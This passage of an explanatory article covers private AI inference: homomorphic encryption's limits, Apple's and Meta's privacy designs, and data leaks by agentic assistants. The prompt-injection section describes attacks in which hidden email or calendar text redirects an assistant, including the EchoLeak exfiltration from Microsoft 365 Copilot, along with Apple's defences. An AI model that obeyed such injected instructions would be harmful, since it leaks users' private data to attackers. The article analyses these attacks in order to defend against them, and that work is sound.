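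For bootstrapping, the server holds a copy of the secret key encrypted under that same key. The system's security therefore also depends on the assumption that publishing this copy is safe, which cryptographers call circular security. Every FHE system that bootstraps relies on this assumption, and nobody has proved it from the lattice assumption alone.

The proof does not guarantee a correct answer. In the example at the start, a dishonest server could add 100 to the second number of the sum, turning (570, 795) into (570, 895). The device would then decrypt the result as 8 instead of 7 without detecting the change. A provider could also save money by running a smaller model. Jayashankar and colleagues state that FHE does not by itself protect against incorrect results, so the user would need additional proof that the server did the right calculation.

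FHE doesn't hide lengths either, from the server's operator or from someone watching the network. An operator whose server receives 16 full ciphertexts can infer that the prompt has about 128 tokens, and can count the tokens the server generates. In AR-HE, the device has to choose the length of the answer in advance, because the server can't detect when the model has finished. This hides where the answer ends, but each unused token takes as much computation as a used one.

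Fan and colleagues exclude side channels from the attacks Themis is meant to protect against. Kanpak and Unat found that AR-HE performed the same number of bootstraps whatever token it produced, so counting them would not reveal the token. The user's device is more exposed, since it holds the key and handles the readable text.

The cryptographers Li and Micciancio showed in 2021 that CKKS also has its own weakness, because a decrypted result contains a trace of the error that protects the key. In the example, the device decrypts (570, 795) to 705. If it shares the exact value 705, anyone with the ciphertext can subtract it from 795 and learn that 570 times the key counts as 90. This equation has no error in it, so it reduces the possible keys from 1,000 to ten. Sharing only the rounded result, 7, would not reveal the error. Kanpak and Unat avoid the problem by never sending decrypted results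 from the device to the server. But an app that uploaded its raw decrypted scores in an error report could put the key at risk.

### Caller lookup and photo search on the iPhone

Apple already uses homomorphic encryption for much smaller calculations. In October 2024 it described two of them, both introduced with iOS 18, on its machine-learning research site. They use a scheme called BFV, which works with whole numbers and gives exact results.

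Live Caller ID Lookup lets a phone ask a server who is calling, or whether to block the call, without revealing the number. The server selects an entry from its database in broadly the same way that AR-HE selects a token. The phone sends an encrypted request that amounts to a 1 for the entry it wants and a 0 for every other entry. The server multiplies each entry by its encrypted number, adds the results and returns the sum, which only the phone can decrypt. The server has to include every entry because skipping the unwanted ones would reveal which one the phone wants.

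Enhanced Visual Search helps people find photos of landmarks. A model on the phone looks for a part of a photo that may contain a landmark and turns that part into a list of numbers. The phone encrypts the list, and Apple's server compares it with the lists for known landmarks by multiplying and adding. The phone decrypts the resulting scores and picks the best match. Neither feature runs a language model on the server, and the calculations need so few multiplications in a row that the server doesn't have to bootstrap.

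Searching every landmark would still take too long, so the phone tells the server which section of the database to search. That could reveal roughly what the photo shows. Apple's phones therefore mix fake requests with the real ones and send both through a relay. The user must again trust the relay's operator not to collude with Apple.

In December 2024 the software developer Jeff Johnson noticed that Apple had turned on Enhanced Visual Search by default. He objected that Apple had not asked before sending data derived from people's photos, and that ordinary users had no way to judge the company's cryptographic claims. Matthew Green also complained that he learned of the feature only after it was active on his phone.

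Apple could reasonably argue that the design kept it from seeing the photos, and it had published its homomorphic encryption software for others to inspect. But Johnson's main objection was about consent, which encryption doesn't provide. Users can turn the feature off in the Photos settings, but their phone may already have sent requests about their pictures by the time they find the switch.

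## An assistant that books a dinner: when private data must leave

Sealed servers and homomorphic encryption can hide a prompt from the company that runs the model, but the restaurant still has to see the booking. Matthew Green raised this problem in June 2026, just after Apple announced Siri AI, using the example of an assistant that arranges a business dinner for six.

The assistant has to find an evening that suits everyone, choose a restaurant, book a table and invite the guests. One guest, Mike, is severely allergic to Szechuan peppercorn. The user knows this from past conversations, and the assistant is useful largely because it can find such details itself.

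| Step | What the assistant reads | What it sends out | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a date | Calendar, messages | An encrypted request to the sealed server | Nobody else, if private inference works |
| Work out what the guests need | Messages, contacts, notes | An encrypted request to the sealed server | Nobody else, if private inference works |
| Find a restaurant | The date, area and guests' needs | Search queries | A search engine or another company's AI model |
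| Book and invite | The chosen restaurant, contact details | A booking, calendar invitations, messages | The restaurant or booking service, and the guests |

How much the search reveals depends on how the assistant words it. A query for a table for six in Soho on Thursday reveals very little. Adding "severe Szechuan peppercorn allergy" reveals a medical detail, though not whose it is. Green also imagines an assistant that sends thirty facts about the guests to a more powerful public model to find a suitable restaurant. If the assistant has read a private conversation about Mike's affair, the affair could be one of those facts, even if the sealed server works perfectly.

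A more careful assistant could send the short query and check the menus for peppercorn inside the sealed server. That would take more computation, because if it found 40 restaurants with menus of 500 tokens each, it would have to read 20,000 tokens. The assistant would also have to decide what each recipient needs to know, which private inference can't do for it. For example, the restaurant's kitchen should be told about the allergy but not the affair.

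### The company that runs the search engine

Green worries first about a company that both designs the assistant and runs the search engine. Users would object if the company scanned their private messages for advertising. But its assistant has to read those messages to be useful, and it turns what it learns into searches that the company receives. A query might draw on a years-old conversation that the user has forgotten. The company also writes the assistant's instructions, so it can influence how much detail each query contains.

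Green argues from incentives and does not show that any company is doing this. Green also thinks Google has been a reasonably good steward of people's searches so far. In its February 2026 policy for Siri, Apple promised not to use transcripts to build marketing profiles and never to sell them. If Apple keeps that promise, much of the concern about advertising is resolved, but users can't verify that Apple is keeping it the way they can verify a server's software.

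Some searches can be private by design. Apple uses a method called private information retrieval to look up callers, and to look up information about images in Visual Intelligence, a feature that identifies what the camera sees. The method suits a database that the server holds. Searching the whole web this way would be much harder, and a restaurant can't take a booking without reading it.

### Messages that give the assistant orders

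Anyone who can send the user an email or a calendar invitation can put text into the assistant's input. A language model receives this text together with the user's instructions and may mistake one for the other, which makes prompt injection possible.

The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an assistant that can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send information out. The dinner assistant does all three. Scientific American describes an example called EchoLeak, which researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would follow them later when the recipient asked about something else. The software automatically loaded an image, which sent the stolen data out without the victim clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have used it.

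Attestation offers no protection against this, because prompt injection makes the approved program do the wrong thing.

Apple accepts that the problem is unsolved. Its developer talk *Secure your app* (2026) uses an invented app that plans tea parties by reading the user's calendar and friends' posts, and describes two ways an injected instruction can do harm. The instruction can change the details of an action, so that a message meant for the user's mother goes to the attacker. It can also change the action itself, so that an assistant asked to summarise an email instead opens the attacker's web page and passes on the email's contents.

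The engineers recommend starting with fixed rules, because developers can check that the rules work. An app can remove sensitive details before they reach the model, require the user to unlock the phone, or ask for confirmation before a risky action. Developers can also use tags to mark untrusted text for the model, but an attacker may find wording that defeats the tags. Apple used some of these defences in Siri AI.

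Siri considers both the action and the circumstances when deciding whether to ask for confirmation. Deleting a photo is an obvious risk, but even setting a timer can be risky, because an attacker could use an injected instruction to store further instructions in the timer's label for the assistant to read later.

A confirmation screen would help if the user noticed a stranger's address among the dinner guests, but it would help less if they approved the invitations without reading them, as someone using an assistant to save time may be tempted to do. Green notes that OpenAI had just introduced a "lockdown mode" that stops ChatGPT from searching the web, because it might upload sensitive documents. An assistant with that restriction could not look for a restaurant online.

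### Whether Siri can reach the internet

A reader who replied to Green's essay thought Green had misunderstood how Siri AI works. The reader said that the phone coordinates each request and calls on cloud models only when needed. The reader also said that Siri's general knowledge comes from an index Apple builds in advance from web pages, and that its models cannot access the public internet. The reader had not kept the sources for these claims and was unsure how Siri could book a table without that access, but suggested it might use apps on the phone.

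Apple's documentation partly supports the first claim. In June, Apple said Siri's "system orchestrator" uses an index of the user's content and a set of app actions, both of which work entirely on the device. But Apple also said its most demanding tasks, including "agentic tool-use", run on Private Cloud Compute in Google's data centres. So the phone may hold the index and carry out the actions while a model in the cloud chooses some of them.

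It is unclear from Apple's search policy whether Siri uses a prepared index. An index would keep the query from the websites Siri draws on, but not from Apple. For searches in general, the data sent can include the user's location and "contextual information". Apple may use the queries to fine-tune its search models, and it may send a small random sample to other search tools to evaluate its results. This information is not linked to the user's account, but a query can still contain a guest's name.

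Some outside evidence supports the claim about internet access. iGeeksBlog's *Apple is making Siri AI say no more clearly*, citing 9to5Mac, reports that the second test version of iOS 27 instructs Siri to refuse requests to summarise links. Siri already couldn't open links. If the released version can't open them either, an attacker could not use the method in Apple's talk, where the assistant opens a malicious page.

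Even an assistant that can't open web pages can send private information to the wrong person. At Apple's June demonstration, described by Scientific American, Siri fetched a World Cup schedule from the internet and found a mention of coconut cookies in the user's messages. It then drafted an invitation with a menu and prepared to send it to a group chat. The task was similar to Green's dinner and combined private messages, outside information and an outgoing message.

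If Siri books the table through a restaurant app, as the reader suggested, the app's terms and privacy policy apply. Apple similarly told developers in its *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026) that Private Cloud Compute's guarantees do not cover data that an app sends to another company's model. The reader's reply is therefore a fair correction to Green's picture of an assistant roaming the web, but Apple can still receive the searches, and other people still receive whatever Siri sends them.

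### Web search in WhatsApp

Meta's October 2026 white paper has a chapter on how an assistant in a sealed machine can search the web. When the model determines that a prompt needs information newer than its training data, such as the news or a sports score, it writes a search query based on the prompt and relevant parts of the conversation. The sealed machine sends this query in readable form to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward it to an outside search company. The results return to the sealed machine, where the model uses them to write its answer.

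Meta limits each web search query to 100 characters and allows at most five queries per prompt. It does not link the queries to the user's identity, and it designs the model and its instructions to include as little information as possible in them. Users can see the exact query and the sources behind an answer, and they can turn web search off.

Together, the two limits allow up to 500 characters to leave for each prompt. If the 80 unread messages in the family's WhatsApp group averaged 60 characters, one prompt could release at most about a tenth of their 4,800 characters. This is useful protection against an attacker who wants the whole conversation, but many secrets are short enough to fit within the limit. "Restaurant table for six Thursday near Baker Street severe Szechuan peppercorn allergy" has 86 characters, and a sentence about Mike's affair could be shorter.

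Both Meta and the search company can read the query. Leaving out the user's identity helps with a question about football scores, but not if the query includes the user's name or a rare illness. The chapter sets no limit on how long either company may keep the query. When users receive the answer, they can check what the assistant sent, but they can't take it back.

Even so, Meta gives users more to check than Apple does, because Meta's users can compare each query with their original prompt. Apple says in its policy only that it may receive all or part of the request. Meta says the five-query limit is partly meant to reduce the risk of prompt injection, a risk it dismisses elsewhere in its white paper.

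### Safety filters inside the sealed machine

Private inference also makes it harder to prevent misuse. A provider that can read prompts can search them for signs of fraud or violence and have staff review suspicious cases. If the provider can't read prompts, it can instead run a classifier inside the sealed machine. This model sorts text into categories, such as allowed and forbidden, so the machine can refuse a request without showing it to anyone.

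The classifier's verdict can be sensitive too. If the provider learned that a prompt had been classified as being about self-harm, it would know something very private without reading the prompt. The verdict could also leak through the size of encrypted traffic. If the classifier returned two bytes for an acceptable prompt and 60 for one that breaks a rule, anyone watching the connection between the machines could tell the two apart.

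For that reason, Meta hides the size of this traffic in WhatsApp's system. The reports users can export from WhatsApp also include fingerprints of "integrity models", which presumably enforce Meta's content rules.

Google filters answers on a separate group of sealed machines, but its technical brief does not discuss safety classifiers or how it hides their verdicts. The brief sets a general rule that no data leaves unless Google has specifically allowed it. Google says it sees only anonymous statistics, such as totals with random noise added to hide each person's contribution. From such totals, it could learn that its filters blocked roughly 1,200 requests in a day without learning who sent them.

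The main argument for such filters is that they let a provider refuse dangerous requests without giving its staff access to everyone's prompts. Green acknowledges that an assistant that reads all of a user's messages could also detect serious crimes, including terrorism and the sharing of child sexual abuse material. Governments that want encrypted messaging services to look for such material have similar reasons to want assistants to look for it.

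But a filter on a server that keeps no record of requests can't detect someone who splits a harmful project across many innocent-looking prompts. Anonymous credentials also make it hard to suspend that person's account. If the filter blocks a harmless question about medication, no employee can review the question and correct the mistake. Attacks can also get past filters, which is why Apple advises developers to rely first on fixed rules and to add methods that work only some of the time as a supplement.

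Green's more fundamental argument against building surveillance into an assistant is that a helpful private assistant differs from a government spy mostly in its instructions, and perhaps in some extra training. A filter that already judges every prompt would only need a way to report what it found.

Meta's transparency log provides some protection against this. If Meta changed its server programs to report the verdicts, researchers could discover the change by inspecting the programs. If Meta instead changed the classifier to block lawful subjects, the change would be harder to detect, because the model is private and researchers would see only a new fingerprint.

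### Changes a government can require

A government might force a company to make such a change. Britain can do so with a Technical Capability Notice, and Green also mentions rules from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and European Commission proposals on encrypted messaging. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies, so a company could have its assistant look for crimes and pass the serious cases to the police. In 2021 Apple proposed a system to check users' photos for child sexual abuse material, but it later dropped the plan.

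Private Cloud Compute's design makes some of these orders harder to carry out in secret. An order to Google alone would not be enough, because Apple has to approve the server software. If Apple publishes the compiled programs as promised, researchers might find an altered version. Because of non-targetability, that version would probably have to run on many servers and affect many people.

A government could avoid these obstacles by requiring a change to the assistant on the phone. The phone already has the user's messages in readable form, and its software can send information to other people and services. Attestation checks only the server, so it would not reveal that the phone's assistant had new instructions to report its owner. Outsiders might still find those instructions by examining the phone's software, as 9to5Mac did when it spotted the new instruction about links in a test version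 of iOS.
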